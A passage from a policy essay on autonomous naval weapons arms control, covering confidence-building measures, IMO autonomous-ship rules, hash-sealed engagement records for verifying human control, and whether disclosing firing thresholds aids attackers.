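The 1972 agreement made collisions fewer and less severe, though Soviet warships still bumped American ones in the 1980s. Measures that need verification may be harder to arrange with China. CNAS reports that Chinese officials tend to want trust before verification, whereas Western governments expect verification to create trust. Either side could suspend most of the proposed measures at any time, and War on the Rocks reports that scenario exercises suggest the measures may fail in a full-blown crisis. They would therefore provide evidence mostly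 about peacetime, when a navy's threshold is probably highest.

Few people have worked on the details. *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, published by Founders Pledge, quotes a workshop participant who believed that one day of discussion had exceeded all previous work on such measures. Founders Pledge is a charity that gave CNAS $100,000 for work on the subject.

Civil shipping has moved further, but slowly. In early 2024 the International Maritime Organization expected voluntary rules for autonomous ships in 2025 and binding ones in 2028. The voluntary code took effect in July 2026, and the binding version is now due in 2032, according to The National Law Review's *The IMO Adopts the First Global Code for Autonomous Ships*. The voluntary code covers only cargo ships and requires a human master who remains responsible and can intervene. Governments will gather operating data before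 they write the binding rules. Navies could gather operating data in the same way without agreeing on how much autonomy to allow.

### Sealed records

Outsiders can sometimes detect automatic fire after an attack. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, suggests looking for reactions too fast for a person, more drones than operators could control, and wreckage without a receiver for commands. But people can program a large group of drones in advance, a military drone may destroy itself, and wreckage may sink at sea. A fast reaction also shows only that a weapon fired by itself, not how strict its settings were.

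A better method would preserve the evidence without publishing it immediately. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, worked on how to check that attacks by uncrewed weapons stay under human control. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, sets out the resulting scheme:

1. The control station records the operator's screen, hands and commands, and the names of the operator and commander. The weapon records when it fires.
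2. A computer turns each recording into a short code, called a hash, which would change if anyone altered a single bit of the recording.
3. The station sends its code to the weapon straight after the engagement. The time stamps and the stored code help prove that a working link existed.
4. An international body collects the codes. It can't reconstruct the recordings from them.
5. Months later, the body picks some attacks, at random or because they look suspicious, and asks for the recordings. It recalculates the codes to check that nobody has changed the files.

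Altmann prefers this to inspecting the software, because armed forces would find inspections too intrusive and could replace the software soon after the inspectors left. But a matching code proves only that a recording hasn't changed since the computer sealed it. Someone could still stage the scene at the console, and Altmann acknowledges that researchers need to study cheating.

The scheme would need two changes to measure risk tolerance. It records attacks but not decisions to hold fire, so a navy would also have to seal records of a random sample of the contacts it left alone. Otherwise, the scheme would show only contacts above the threshold for attack. It would also have to extend beyond remotely operated weapons to a ship's own defences, which involve the hardest machine-speed decisions. Altmann would exempt automatic close-in weapons from a ban and leaves the question of how the scheme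 should treat them to later research.

Governments may refuse to let outsiders measure their navies' risk tolerance. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), at Uppsala University, studied 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40 per cent of the weapons they regulate had no oversight.

### Would disclosure help an attacker?

Navies hide their settings because an enemy who knew them could fly just outside the limits or imitate the kind of contact the crew was most reluctant to shoot.

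Altmann answers that the codes reveal nothing useful and that the recordings become available only when they no longer matter to the fighting. Altmann is right about the codes, but a delay of months may be too short for a warship. Missiles stay in service for decades, and a navy may keep the same firing rule against a given missile for years, so a recording from last year could expose a setting the crew still uses.

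The objection is much weaker for information that doesn't describe a particular firing rule. A navy could publish how many harmless contacts its ships assessed in a year, how many of those they fired on and how many attackers they missed, with separate totals for automatic and manual modes. An attacker would learn roughly how cautious the navy was, but not how fast or high a contact must be for a gun to fire on it. The navy could also publish the stopping rules for its tests and the rank of the officer who may switch on automatic fire.

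Some disclosure would make a warship safer. If airlines and fishing crews know which behaviour it treats as threatening, they can avoid it, and fewer harmless aircraft and boats will look like attackers. An enemy can use the same advice to disguise an attack, so a navy would have to keep it general. If even yearly totals seemed too revealing, officials could show them to a parliamentary committee in private, though the public would then have to trust the committee's judgement.
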